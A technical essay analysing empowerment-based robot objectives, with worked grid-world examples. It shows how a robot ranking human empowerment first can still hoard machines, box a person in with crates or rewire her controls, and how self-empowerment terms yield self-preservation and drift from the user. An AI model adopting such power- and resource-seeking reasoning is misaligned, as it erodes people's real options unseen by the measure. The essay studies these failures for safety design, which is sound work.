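# When human empowerment is saturated and an AI's own empowerment decides

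## Measuring and ranking the empowerment of a human and a robot

A designer can tell a robot to keep a person's options as wide as possible, and to look after its own options only where that doesn't reduce the person's. If nothing the robot does changes the person's options, as the robot measures them, every action scores the same on the first instruction and the robot chooses by the second. It may then collect tools, space or spare parts, because those widen its own options. So far, the case that this failure can happen rests partly on definitions and partly on experiments that each show a piece of it.

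Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure used in both instructions in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a single scoring function for any agent that has sensors and actuators (the actions that a model lets the agent take), to replace the ones that designers tune by hand for each system. They noticed that nearby sugar lets a bacterium do more, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and they used empowerment to measure how much an agent can do.

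### The formula

The number comes from information theory, where the capacity of a channel is the largest amount of information that a received signal can carry about the signal someone sent. Klyubin and his co-authors took the agent's actions as the sent signal and its own later sensor reading as the received one, with the environment as the wire between them:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(r)=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\,S_{t+n}\mid r)$$

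Here $r$ is the state of the world at time $t$, when the calculation starts. $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions from that time on, $a^n$ is one particular sequence, and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading after the last action. The number of steps $n$ is called the horizon, or lookahead. $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that the sensor reading provides about the actions. It equals $H(S_{t+n})-H(S_{t+n}\mid A^n)$, with both terms taken in state $r$. $H$ is entropy, so this is the uncertainty about the reading minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a^n)$ on the possible sequences. Most published calculations fix each sequence in advance, so the agent cannot react to what it senses along the way.

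*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper of the same year by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, compares two agents. One has a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived result, so it has no control over the world and its empowerment is zero bits. The other can reliably bring about two distinguishable states, so its empowerment is one bit. In the survey chapter *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derived the general result for worlds without chance. There the subtracted term is zero and the remaining entropy is greatest when all reachable readings are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of readings the agent can reach. Noise lowers empowerment because an option the agent cannot reliably bring about counts for less than a full option.

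Empowerment measures what an agent could do rather than what it does, because the maximum allows any sequence of actions, including ones the agent would never choose. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compared this to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell of its body. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, describe an agent that likes to stand where it could jump off a cliff. It does not jump, since the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back. To choose an action, an agent that maximizes empowerment predicts the states that could follow each available action, computes its empowerment in those states, and takes the action with the highest average empowerment. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a 2025 primer on measures of this type, states the same rule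 in current notation.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the channel capacity "potential empowerment" and distinguishes it from "effective empowerment", the mutual information that a particular policy realizes. A hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there has potential empowerment, and hikers who set off down different trails are exercising it. The paper's theorems also give a reason not to treat bits as a measure of benefit. High potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a later task if the world has finitely many states and the tasks favour no direction over another. In a continuous world, a state can have unlimited empowerment and offer almost no such ability, so a person with a high score may still lack the option she wants.

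### Whose actions, whose sensors

The formula does not require the actions and sensors to belong to the agent that chooses. This let Salge and Polani define separate quantities for a scene with one person and one robot.

Human empowerment measures how much the person's actions can affect her own sensors, with the robot treated as part of her environment. The robot chooses its own actions to make this value high. Robot self-empowerment measures how much the robot's actions can affect its own sensors, with the person treated as part of the environment. Transfer empowerment measures how much one agent's actions can affect the other agent's sensors. Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction, which gives the robot reason to stay where the person can affect it and to respond to her consistently. If the robot maximized robot-to-human empowerment instead, it would gain by taking control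 of shared things away from her.

These quantities depend heavily on what each party can sense in the model. Salge and Polani point out that if the person and the robot both sensed everything, human empowerment and human-to-robot transfer empowerment would be equal. The robot also has to identify the person in the scene and model what she can do and perceive. It therefore maximizes the empowerment of a modelled human, which does not protect any ability that the model leaves out.

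### Why the measure has a ceiling

For finite sets of actions and sensor states, empowerment obeys an upper bound:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(r)\;\le\;\min\left(n\log_2|\mathcal{A}|,\;\log_2|\mathcal{S}|\right)$$

$|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions available at each step, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of distinct sensor states. A sensor reading can provide at most $n\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ bits about the action sequence, because there are $|\mathcal{A}|^n$ possible sequences, and at most $\log_2|\mathcal{S}|$ bits, because the reading has only $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible values.

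A short horizon keeps the left-hand quantity small. With one step and five actions, empowerment cannot exceed about 2.3 bits, whatever the surroundings. Salge and colleagues note that a one-step calculation generally gives an agent in a locked room the same value as an agent in an open field, as long as the walls are a step away. Klyubin and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the measure reflects only the features of the environment that the agent's actions can reach within the horizon. Designers still have a practical reason to keep $n$ low, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with $n$. Five actions over ten steps give nearly ten million sequences.

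Having few actuators limits the same product. If the model allows a person only two actions per step, her empowerment over $n$ steps can never exceed $n$ bits. A model in which she can only walk leaves out anything she might do with a telephone.

A coarse sensor caps the empowerment that can be measured. In an early demonstration, Klyubin and colleagues gave a simulated agent a sensor with 16 states, which limited its empowerment to 4 bits, and evolved sets of actions for it at six starting places. When the agent's step length was limited, three places reached 4 bits and the three farthest from the centre reached 2.8. When the agent could jump farther, all six places reached 4 bits, so the measure no longer distinguished between them.

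That result also shows why a longer horizon may not solve the problem. A longer horizon raises the limit set by the actions, but empowerment may then reach the limit set by the sensors. Salge and colleagues describe a maze of a hundred squares in which an agent with a hundred-step horizon can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is the same everywhere. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings too powerful to find one situation better than another.

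In many worlds the true maximum is well below the bound, because different action sequences lead to the same place. Five steps on an open grid allow 11.6 bits of action sequences but only 61 destinations, or 5.9 bits.

### Strict priority and weighted sums

Suppose the robot has computed two numbers for every action $a$ it could take next: $V_H(a)$, the human empowerment it expects to follow, and $V_R(a)$, the self-empowerment it expects to follow. The designer has to decide how the two combine. Lexicographic priority works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only between words that share a first letter:

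$$T=\arg\max_{a} V_H(a),\qquad a^*\in\arg\max_{a\in T} V_R(a)$$

$T$ is the tie set, the actions that are equally good, and best, for human empowerment. The robot picks from that set whichever action leaves it most empowered. No gain to the robot, however large, can justify an action outside $T$. A weighted sum has no such wall:

$$a^*\in\arg\max_{a}\left(w_H V_H(a)+w_R V_R(a)\right)$$

If both weights are positive, the robot will give up one bit of human empowerment whenever doing so brings it more than $w_H/w_R$ bits of its own empowerment.

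Strict priority therefore looks like the safer of the two rules, though Salge and Polani doubted that the robot's empowerment would affect any choices under it, since they expected human empowerment always to differ at least slightly between actions. If $V_H(a)$ instead equals the same constant $c$ for every action, both rules choose the action with the highest $V_R$. The weighted score is then $w_H c+w_R V_R(a)$, and $w_H c$ doesn't affect which action scores highest, however large $w_H$ is.

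### Saturated and insensitive

Human empowerment is saturated when it has the highest value that the modelled actuators, sensors and horizon allow. It is insensitive, or flat, when it has the same value whichever action the robot takes, whether that value is high or low. Either condition can hold without the other. A person behind a locked door may have hardly any options. If the robot can neither open the door nor change her options in any other way, her empowerment is insensitive but far from saturated. If the door is open and she has every modelled option available, her empowerment is saturated, but it is still sensitive to the robot's actions if the robot could lower it by blocking the doorway.

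Strict priority therefore still gives the person some protection when her empowerment is saturated. It rules out parking in the doorway, whatever the robot would gain, because that lowers $V_H$. The robot's own term decides only among the tied actions, which all keep $V_H$ at its maximum. But that set can be very large, and it includes any action whose harm the model doesn't detect. If the robot's sensors record only where she is standing, and its horizon is a few steps, it could empty her bank account or lock a door she will need next week without changing $V_H$.

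The robot's self-empowerment has a ceiling of the same form, set by its own actions and sensor states. The two ceilings can be far apart, so a robot with many actuators and fine sensors can keep increasing its own empowerment long after the person's has stopped rising.

### Reasons for a robot term

A designer could avoid all this by leaving $V_R$ out, but Salge and Polani had several reasons for including it. A robot that breaks down can no longer affect anything, so its empowerment falls to zero. A robot that maximizes its empowerment therefore avoids its own destruction without needing a separate penalty. It also stays ready for a wider range of problems, which makes it a more reliable tool. Finally, they wanted a way of "breaking action equivalence", meaning choosing sensibly between actions that do the main job equally well.

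The robot term, then, is partly there to break ties. This is harmless, and even useful, when the tied actions are two routes across a room. It may not be harmless when nearly every action the robot could take is tied, because the term then chooses among almost all of them.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, make a broader case for self-directed drives. They want artificial agents that maintain themselves, and they formalize that drive as empowerment. They argue that over long horizons such agents will often find that their own options depend on other agents' options, so care for others can grow out of care for oneself. They concede that an agent may gain in the short term by restricting others, but think this frequently backfires in open-ended environments. So far this is an argument, though they outline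 a reinforcement-learning framework for examining it. It also helps little in the tied case, where the robot's actions make no difference to the person's options, because the robot then cannot widen its own options by widening hers.

Klyubin and colleagues summed up empowerment maximization as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and a tie on human empowerment is one such case. In the companion paper, they suggested as a rule of thumb that anyone who does not know what to do should choose actions that lead to more status, power, money and control. They also wrote that an agent can raise its empowerment by moving to a part of the world where its actions have more reliable effects, or by improving its own sensors and actuators. They had animals and evolution in mind, but for a robot that cannot further increase a person's empowerment, improving its actuators could mean acquiring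 more machines.

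## A worked example: a person in a hall and a robot collecting machines

Suppose a person is standing in a hall and a robot is working in a storeroom far away. The robot can acquire machines, and its rule is to put her empowerment first and its own second. Nobody has run this illustrative case as an experiment, but it is small enough that readers can check by hand every step from the rule to the robot's behaviour.

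### What the person can do

The floor of the hall is a grid of square cells, with no walls near her. At each step she can stay where she is or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. The robot's model of her has a single sensor, which reports her position. Klyubin and colleagues studied an agent with the same grid, actions and sensor in 2005, so readers can check her half of the example against published values.

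Chance plays no part in the hall, so her empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells she could end up on. There are 4 cells exactly one step away from her, 8 cells exactly two steps away, and in general $4k$ cells exactly $k$ steps away. With her own cell included, the number she can reach in $n$ steps is

$$1+4(1+2+\dots+n)=2n^2+2n+1$$

She can end on the nearer cells as well as the farthest ones because she can stand still for any spare steps. If she had to move at every step, she would alternate between black and white squares, as on a chessboard, and could end on only $(n+1)^2$ cells.

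The robot calculates her empowerment by looking two steps ahead. She can reach 13 cells in two steps, which gives 3.70 bits. That is the most her five actions allow on this grid, so her empowerment is saturated.

### What the robot can do

Each machine in the storeroom has one on/off switch. At every step the robot can acquire one more machine, flip the switch on one it already holds, or wait. Its sensor reads the switch settings of the machines it holds.

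To keep the arithmetic short, the robot computes its own empowerment one step ahead and counts only those settings. Within that calculation, acquiring a machine is equivalent to waiting, since neither changes a setting. A robot with $m$ machines can therefore produce $m+1$ different readings, by flipping any one switch or by leaving them all alone:

$$V_R=\log_2(m+1)$$

The robot has 2 bits of empowerment with three machines and 10 bits with 1,023. The gain from each extra machine falls quickly. The first adds 1 bit, the second 0.58 and the third 0.42. The robot needs another 1,024 machines to get from 10 bits to 11.

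Klyubin and colleagues found a small version of this effect when they put a box on their grid. An agent that could push the box and sense its position had 5.93 bits of five-step empowerment when the box was out of reach and up to 7.79 bits when it was close by. They described the box as "an extra reservoir for empowerment". A machine that the robot can switch and sense adds to the robot's empowerment in the same way. The hall example differs in that the robot can go and get more machines, while their agent had only one box.

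The exact formula for the robot's empowerment matters little, because the argument depends only on each new machine increasing it. If the robot could set every switch in a single step, it would have $2^m$ possible readings and $m$ bits, so each new machine would add a whole bit. If it looked two steps ahead while flipping one switch at a time, three machines would give it 7 readings and 2.81 bits. In all these versions, one more machine adds empowerment.

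### The tie set

Nothing that the robot does in the storeroom changes which cells the person can reach in two steps. Her value is therefore the same after each of its actions:

$$V_H(\text{acquire})=V_H(\text{flip})=V_H(\text{wait})=\log_2 13\approx 3.70$$

The best available human value is 3.70 bits, and every action achieves it. The tie set $T$ therefore contains all the robot's actions, and the robot chooses among them by its own empowerment. Acquiring a machine leaves it with $\log_2(m+2)$ bits, while flipping a switch or waiting leaves it with $\log_2(m+1)$, so it acquires the machine. At the next step it has one more machine and faces the same choice, and the same reasoning applies for any $m$.

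The 1,024th machine adds only 0.0014 bits, but this is enough to decide the robot's choice because the rule weighs nothing against it. A penalty of 0.01 bits per machine would stop the robot at 143, but the rule has no penalty, and the example ignores other limits on a real robot's growth. Neither $V_H$ nor $V_R$ depends on what the machines are for or who owns them, so both would be the same whether the machines were broken fans or the pumps that supply the building with water.

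This can happen even when the person's empowerment is below its maximum. If she stood in a corner, with walls on two sides, she could reach only 6 cells in two steps and would have 2.58 bits. In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues computed two-step values from 1.58 to 3.70 bits, depending on where the agent stood. Ji and colleagues used a version of the measure in which the agent can react as it goes, and found the highest value at the centre of a small bounded grid. Walls make the person's empowerment depend on where she stands but not on what the robot does, so the robot in the storeroom would go on collecting as before.

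What she can sense matters more. Suppose she has a remote control with one button, which switches a lamp on and off. If the model's sensor still reports only her position, pressing the button looks the same as standing still. Her value is 3.70 bits with or without the lamp, so the robot can take it. If the sensor also reports the lamp's state, she can reach 13 cells with the lamp unchanged, or press the button once and be on any of 5 cells with the lamp switched. That makes 18 distinguishable outcomes, or 4.17 bits. Taking the lamp would then lower her value by 0.47 bits, so under strict priority the robot must leave it.

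Only the robot's model of the person differs between the two versions. The box experiment showed the same effect for a single agent. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box.

### Blocking a distant cell

So far the robot has stayed out of the hall. Now suppose it has three machines and the only ones left come in a crate of four. The crate can only go on one cell of the hall, ten steps from the person, and nobody can move it afterwards. Taking it would give the robot seven machines and raise its empowerment from 2 bits to 3. The person is reading and stays where she is.

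With a horizon of two steps, the person can reach 13 cells whether or not the crate is there. Accepting the crate is in the tie set, so the robot accepts it.

With a horizon of ten steps, the outcome changes. She can reach 221 cells without the crate and 220 with it. She loses only one because no ten-step route to any other cell passes through a cell that is itself ten steps away. Her loss is

$$\log_2 221-\log_2 220\approx 0.0065\text{ bits}$$

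The crate is no longer in the tie set, and strict priority forbids the robot to accept it.

Klyubin and colleagues also report a parallel to this case, with an immovable box. An agent more than five cells from the box still had 5.93 bits of five-step empowerment, because it could reach 61 cells. Nearer the box, empowerment fell to as little as 5.86 bits, which corresponds to 58 reachable cells.

A robot with a two-step horizon will register the crate only if the person walks to within two steps of it. She can then reach 12 cells instead of 13, a loss of 0.12 bits. By then the robot cannot undo the loss, because every action it has left gives her the same 12 cells. Her empowerment is lower but again doesn't depend on what the robot does, so the robot's own empowerment term again decides its action.

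More crates make this worse. Each of the person's moves changes her distance from her starting cell by exactly one, so she can't get beyond the 12 cells that are exactly three steps away without crossing one of them. If the robot put a crate on every one, she would be permanently shut into 13 cells. Her two-step empowerment would still be 3.70 bits, its maximum, while she stood in the middle. Strict priority would have allowed every crate, as long as the robot expected her to stay put while it worked, and each crate would have added to the robot's own empowerment. A ten-step horizon would not prevent this. The robot would need 44 crates, placed eleven steps away, and her measured empowerment would stay at 7.79 bits.

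Salge and Polani call the time horizon a critical limitation of the method. They think the method is best suited to preventing obstruction and interference with immediate consequences, and they expect longer-term effects to require new methods. The ring of crates is a crude obstruction, yet the robot still misses it if the crates are one step too far away.

### A person with two buttons

In the hall, a longer horizon lets the robot detect a crate it would otherwise miss. But a longer horizon helps less when the person can do almost nothing in the model.

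Suppose she sits in front of two buttons and presses one of them once. Two possible presses can have at most two outcomes, so her empowerment cannot exceed $\log_2 2=1$ bit. It reaches 1 bit when the two outcomes are reliable and look different to her, whether one button opens the front door and the other calls a doctor, or one turns a lamp red and the other turns it green.

The robot could therefore take the door opener and the telephone for itself and connect her buttons to the lamp. If it started with three machines, it would then have five, and its own empowerment would rise from 2 bits to 2.58. The person's empowerment would stay at 1 bit, so the swap is in the tie set. If no other action brings the robot more than one machine, strict priority requires the swap.

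The rule does protect the difference between the buttons. If the robot wired both to the same outcome, she would have 0 bits. If it left the second button unreliable, so that half the time it did the same thing as the first, she would have 0.32 bits. Strict priority rules out both because the robot has actions that leave her with the full bit, but the two working buttons she ends up with do nothing she cares about.

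Better sensors would not help her, because the number of presses sets the limit. Salge and colleagues leave how much power and sensor resolution an agent should have as an open research question. In the two-button case, whoever writes the robot's model of the person must decide, and a bad choice would not show up in the computed value, which is 1 bit either way.

### Would a weighted sum do better?

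A designer might hope to avoid this by adding the two values together, with more weight on the person's. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton used such a sum to control a computer-game companion in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016). They gave a weight of 0.5 to the player's empowerment, 0.2 to the companion's own, and 0.3 to the companion's influence on what the player senses, and found these weights by experiment. The hall example leaves out the third term, which would add zero to every score because nothing the robot does from the storeroom can affect the person's position sensor within two steps.

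But when the human term is flat, it adds the same amount to every score, so the weighted sum picks the same action as strict priority. For example, at a horizon of two steps, accepting the crate scores $0.5\times3.70+0.2\times3=2.45$ and waiting scores $0.5\times3.70+0.2\times2=2.25$, so the robot accepts the crate, as it did under strict priority.

At a horizon of ten steps, the weighted sum allows the crate but strict priority rules it out. In the weighted sum, the person's loss of 0.0065 bits now subtracts $0.5\times0.0065\approx0.003$, while the robot's gain of 1 bit adds $0.2\times1=0.2$, about sixty times as much.

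With these weights, the robot gives up one bit of the person's empowerment whenever it gets more than 2.5 bits of its own in return. This protects her less at a longer horizon, because her measured losses are smaller. The table compares the distant cell with a cell right next to her. Blocking the adjacent cell removes that cell and the cells straight behind it that she can no longer reach in time by walking around.

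| Blocked cell | Horizon | Cells she can reach | Her loss (bits) | Robot gain that outweighs it (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps away | 2 | 13 of 13 | 0 | Any gain |
| Ten steps away | 10 | 220 of 221 | 0.0065 | 0.016 |
| Next to her | 2 | 11 of 13 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Next to her | 10 | 218 of 221 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

Extending the horizon from two steps to ten brings the distant cell into the calculation, but it also shrinks the loss from blocking the nearby cell to about a twelfth of its former size. The loss is smaller because the robot now compares it with 221 possible destinations. This is not a drawback under strict priority, where the size of the loss is irrelevant. Under a weighted sum, a designer who lengthens the horizon would also have to reconsider the weights.

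Under the weighted sum, the robot's diminishing returns help the person. The crate of four machines is worth 1 bit to a robot with three machines but only about 0.006 bits to a robot with 1,023. At a horizon of ten steps, a robot with these weights would leave the crate alone once it already had 350 machines. When the human term is flat, as it is at a horizon of two steps, the robot takes the crate however many machines it already has.

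Guckelsberger and colleagues doubted that their exact weights would work in an arbitrary game. As one alternative, they proposed a strict order, with the player's empowerment first and the other two terms after it. In the hall, the designer would then not need to choose relative weights. But the robot could never make a trade that the person might welcome, such as giving up one cell ten steps away so that the robot could fetch its own spare parts.

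Salge and Polani press this objection with an extreme case, in which a robot must either scratch one person or let every peaceful robot on Earth be destroyed. Under a strict ranking, the robot spares the person the scratch and lets the robots be destroyed. They think some harms must be small enough to accept, but they did not have a non-arbitrary way to set the weights either. A designer who wants to keep the ranking can have the robot ignore losses of human empowerment below some tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 bits would put the distant crate back in the tie set at a horizon of ten steps and still keep the robot from blocking the cell next to her.

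## The laser-barrier robot: where human empowerment stops depending on the robot

In the hall, the robot was too far away to affect the person's measured empowerment. Salge and Polani note that distance has the same effect in a simulation they published. Yet in the same paper they argue against strict priority on the grounds that such ties will not arise.

### Human empowerment by robot position

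The simulation takes place on a continuous floor with walls and a laser beam. The beam stops the person from passing but doesn't harm the robot, which can block it with its body. The person's sensor measures only her position, so her empowerment reflects how freely she can move. Salge and Polani placed her close to the beam, computed her empowerment for each place where the robot could stand, and shaded the floor to show the results.

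The human's empowerment is highest when the robot is towards the right-hand wall, where its body blocks the beam and lets her walk past. It is low when the robot is right next to her, because the robot is in her way. When the robot is farther away, its exact position has no influence on her empowerment. Salge and Polani explain that at that distance the robot doesn't interact with the loop from her actions to her sensors.

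In the flat region the person's empowerment is insensitive but not saturated, since the robot could still raise it by standing in front of the beam. A greedy robot compares only the states that its next action could lead to. In the middle of the flat region these all have the same value, so the human term doesn't favor any action, even though the robot could remove the barrier in front of the person. A robot that computed the whole map could find the best position and plan a route to it, but Salge and Polani call this infeasible in general.

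The high region becomes pronounced only when the person is close to the beam. In Quanta Magazine's interview *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Salge said that the robot's incentive to block the laser grows as she approaches and is even stronger when she stands right next to it. If the beam is beyond her horizon, blocking it adds nothing to what she can reach, so the robot has no reason to go there in advance.

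Salge and Polani mapped the robot's own empowerment in a separate scene rather than adding it to this one. There, a safety mechanism switches the robot off whenever it comes within a fixed distance of the person, which reduces its empowerment to zero. Its empowerment is also low just outside that distance, because she might walk towards it. They predicted her movements over the next three steps from 2,000 random paths. When they gave the robot a more accurate model, in which she was heading for the upper left, it could stay close to her and lose less empowerment, as long as it kept to the side away from where she was heading. They conclude that a robot driven only by its own empowerment is likely to drift away from a person who offers it no particular benefit. They also describe a physical robot from 2013 that tried to keep its empowerment high while following someone. It avoided a narrow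 passage that separated the two of them, and its designers had to hard-code the following behaviour.

Under strict priority, a greedy robot in the flat part of the laser room would probably drift away from a person it could have helped. This is an inference from two separate simulations. Neither gives the robot anything to collect, and the robot senses only its own position, so the simulations support the tie and the drifting but not the hoarding in the storeroom example.

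### The argument against strict priority

Salge and Polani reject a strict order because "one can always expect some minimal non-trivial gradient" in human empowerment, meaning a difference in value between the robot's options. If there is always such a difference, the tie set shrinks to a single action, and the robot's own empowerment and any other lower-ranked terms never affect its choice.

In the storeroom, by contrast, the human term never affected the robot's choice. The laser map is a counterexample to "always", since the robot's position in the flat region makes no difference to human empowerment. But a single room with one beam is a very simple world, and the claim might still hold in most others. Whether it does depends partly on what the robot can affect and partly on how it computes the values it compares.

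### Counting outcomes in a discrete model

In a discrete world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of a whole number of outcomes, so it cannot vary by arbitrarily small amounts. In the survey by Salge and colleagues, the one-step empowerment map of the hundred-square maze has only five different values, because an agent with five actions has at most five outcomes, so at least twenty squares must share a value.

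The same limit applies to a robot that compares its actions by their effect on someone else. The person in the hall can reach at most 13 cells in two steps, so her two-step empowerment can take only 13 values. If the robot had 1,000 possible actions, at least 77 of them would give her the same value. Only ties at the top of the ranking affect strict priority, and the ties will be there if most of the robot's actions don't affect her empowerment and none increases it.

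Researchers who run such models have to plan for ties. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) compares other agents with one that maximizes its own empowerment in a deterministic world, and has this agent choose at random when the next states are tied. Salge told Quanta Magazine about a tie in human empowerment, in which a game companion's model gave the same value to shooting the player and not shooting him.

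### Continuous models and noise

Ties can be universal in continuous models without chance, even though they ought to be rarer when positions can vary by any amount. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, note that empowerment is always at its maximum if every action leads to a different state, and that simulations of continuous control tasks with deterministic dynamics usually have this property. Suppose the robot tied a weight to the person that cut each of her steps to a hundredth of its length. Her possible end points would still all be different, so her computed empowerment would not fall.

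Jung and his co-authors deal with this by adding a little Gaussian noise, which they interpret as limited precision in the agent's actions or sensors. Two end points then count as separate options only to the extent that the noise doesn't blur them together. The designer has to choose the amount of noise, but *C-STEP* (2026) includes a derivation in which this choice does not affect which states score highest:

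$$C(s)=\max_{p(a)} h\big(g(s,A)\big)-\log_2\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\right)$$

Here $g(s,A)$ is the outcome that action $A$ would have in state $s$ without noise, and $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The differential entropy $h$ measures how widely the outcomes spread. If $\varepsilon$ is the same in every state, the last term is constant and cancels in comparisons between states. The formula works when the noise is small compared with the spread of the outcomes.

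Suppose the person can reach any point along ten metres of corridor. Her empowerment is about 7.9 bits with noise of one centimetre and about 11.2 bits with noise of one millimetre. If the robot occupies the last centimetre, she loses 0.0014 bits in both cases. Under strict priority, the robot may not stand there, even if every other spot is under a falling shelf. Salge and Polani's worry is justified here, because almost anything the robot does near her will change her reach slightly, and that change outranks everything else.

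Where the robot has no influence, though, noise lowers the person's empowerment by the same amount whatever the robot does, so it creates no gradient. The map of the laser room still has a flat region, although the room is a continuous world.

Salge and Polani could reply that realistic noise has no sharp edge. With Gaussian noise, the person always has some chance of going far beyond her intended path and bumping into a distant robot, so the robot's position always matters a little. This is mathematically correct, but the chance of an error of more than eight standard deviations in one direction is about $6\times10^{-16}$, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. A robot much farther away than eight standard deviations would compute exactly the same value for human empowerment whichever action it considered, so its actions would still be tied.

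### Estimates from samples

So far the robot has computed empowerment directly from its model. Ji and colleagues know of no earlier method that maximizes potential empowerment at scale in continuous worlds with many dimensions, so a robot in a real building would have to rely on approximations. Jung and colleagues drew random outcomes for each action sequence and averaged over them. Salge and colleagues report that all the applications presented in that work had to run offline because they were too slow for use on a robot.

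An approximate model can show a difference in empowerment where none exists. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent on a line that can move 0.2 units at a time, with a model that rounds positions to whole numbers. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it appears to have only one possible outcome. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it appears to have two. The rounding alone produces this one-bit difference, since the line is the same everywhere. If the agent were a person, a robot that used this model and gave her empowerment strict priority would push her from 1.0 to 1.5, no matter how much it lost by doing so.

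An approximation can also hide a difference in empowerment. If the robot divides the outcomes into very many bins and draws only a few samples, each action's outcomes will tend to land in bins of their own. Salge and colleagues warn that every action then looks perfectly distinguishable, so the estimated empowerment is at its maximum in every situation. A robot using this estimate could park in the doorway without detecting any loss of empowerment for the person.

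Even with sensible bins, the estimates contain random error. If single samples vary by about one bit, the robot must average roughly 24,000 of them to reduce the standard error to 0.0065 bits, which was the person's loss from the crate ten steps away. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) introduced a method for deterministic worlds that requires less computation because it estimates empowerment from a sample of the possible action sequences. With this method, two robot positions that leave the person exactly the same options could still get different estimates, because the two samples may reach different numbers of destinations.

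Other methods compute a lower bound on empowerment instead. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) avoids such bounds to get a more stable estimate, and its estimator works from images of a pendulum. A bound may lie farther below the true value for one action than for another, and a robot that ranks its actions by strict priority would treat that difference in error as a real difference in empowerment.

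With noisy estimates, a strict ranking seems to behave as Salge and Polani expected. Actions that are truly tied on human empowerment receive slightly different estimates, so the robot takes the one with the highest estimate, and its own empowerment never affects the choice. In the storeroom, the robot would acquire a machine about a third of the time instead of at every step, assuming the errors favour none of its three actions.

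But a designer who saw a robot acting on random errors would want to correct it. One way is to add a tolerance, which turns the small differences back into ties. Another is to evaluate every action with the same random draws, so that the errors cancel and the estimates are identical where the robot has no influence on the person. With either correction, the robot's own empowerment again determines its choice, which makes the storeroom failure more likely.

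Salge and Polani's worry therefore applies to a robot that can affect the person within the horizon and measures small effects precisely. The opposite worry applies when the robot cannot affect her within the horizon, when the model counts only coarse outcomes, or when the differences fall within a tolerance. The same robot can have both problems. Near the person in the laser room, it would give up its own survival to gain her a few more centimetres of floor, but on the far side of the room it would follow only its own empowerment.

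### Adding human-to-robot transfer empowerment

Salge and Polani introduced transfer empowerment partly because neither human empowerment nor robot empowerment reliably keeps the robot from drifting away. They wanted the robot to maintain "operational proximity", which means staying where the person's actions can affect it. This might mean standing beside her or staying in view from across the room.

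In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, the human can influence the robot only through its safety shutdown. She can stop the robot by walking towards it or let it keep moving by staying away, so her movements affect where it ends up. The map of human-to-robot transfer empowerment shows a ring of slightly higher values around her at the shutdown distance. The robot's own empowerment starts to drop in the same place. They explain that control over a shared variable, here the robot's position, is limited, so whatever control one party gains, the other loses.

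In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it has a direct line of sight to her. Transfer empowerment is then high wherever the robot can see her and is not so close that it shuts down, and it is highest some distance away from her. She influences the robot through its own sensors and actions.

Those responses are Salge and Polani's main reason for preferring the human-to-robot direction. The robot can change how it responds to the person, so it can raise the value by becoming more predictable. In the robot-to-human direction, the value depends on how she reacts. The robot cannot redesign her reactions, and Salge and Polani think she shouldn't have to adapt herself for its benefit. They also want to avoid giving the robot an incentive to take control away from her, as the robot-to-human direction would.

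In the line-of-sight simulation, the transfer term would break some of the ties that human empowerment leaves. Suppose a robot is at the edge of a wall, where one step leads into view and another leads out of it. The transfer term would give the robot a reason to stay in view even if both steps left the human's own options unchanged. If the terms were applied in a strict order, with the transfer term after human empowerment and before robot empowerment, it would settle that choice before the robot's own empowerment was considered.

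But transfer empowerment also has flat regions. With only the shutdown mechanism, it is zero when the person can't reach the robot within the horizon, and the robot's next step will usually leave it at zero. With line of sight, the same is true when the robot is well behind a wall. If the person's own empowerment is also flat there, the robot's own empowerment determines what it does.

Transfer empowerment also has a ceiling. Suppose the robot is in the open hall, with a clear view of the person, and copies each of her moves. In two steps she can send it to any of 13 cells, so transfer empowerment is 3.70 bits wherever the robot has enough free floor around it. While its wheels copy her moves, its arms can pick up machines, which increases the robot's own empowerment and leaves transfer empowerment at 3.70 bits.

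The term doesn't distinguish useful responses from useless ones either. Salge and Polani note that the calculation rewards a consistent response, whichever robot action follows each of the person's actions. A robot that fetched itself one machine when she stepped left and a different one when she stepped right would get the same score as a robot that fetched her coat or her glasses, if its sensors registered the difference. Its behaviour would be predictable, so she could learn to use it, but what it did might not be useful to her.

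Another limitation is that the calculation uses action sequences fixed in advance. In the line-of-sight simulation, the robot reacts to the person, but in the calculation she can't react to the robot partway through a sequence. Salge and Polani expect that a proper treatment of several agents will need action sequences that can respond to events as they happen.

### Self-preservation from a longer horizon

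Salge and Polani conjecture that the robot might not need the separate terms if it maximized human empowerment alone over a long enough horizon. People build robots to increase their own options, so a robot that stays in working order and responds to its user already serves her future empowerment, and both behaviours might emerge without terms of their own. This would also supply the non-arbitrary trade-off that Salge and Polani could not find for a weighted sum. In their scratch example, a far-sighted robot would accept the scratch because the rescued robots would go on to prevent many worse injuries.

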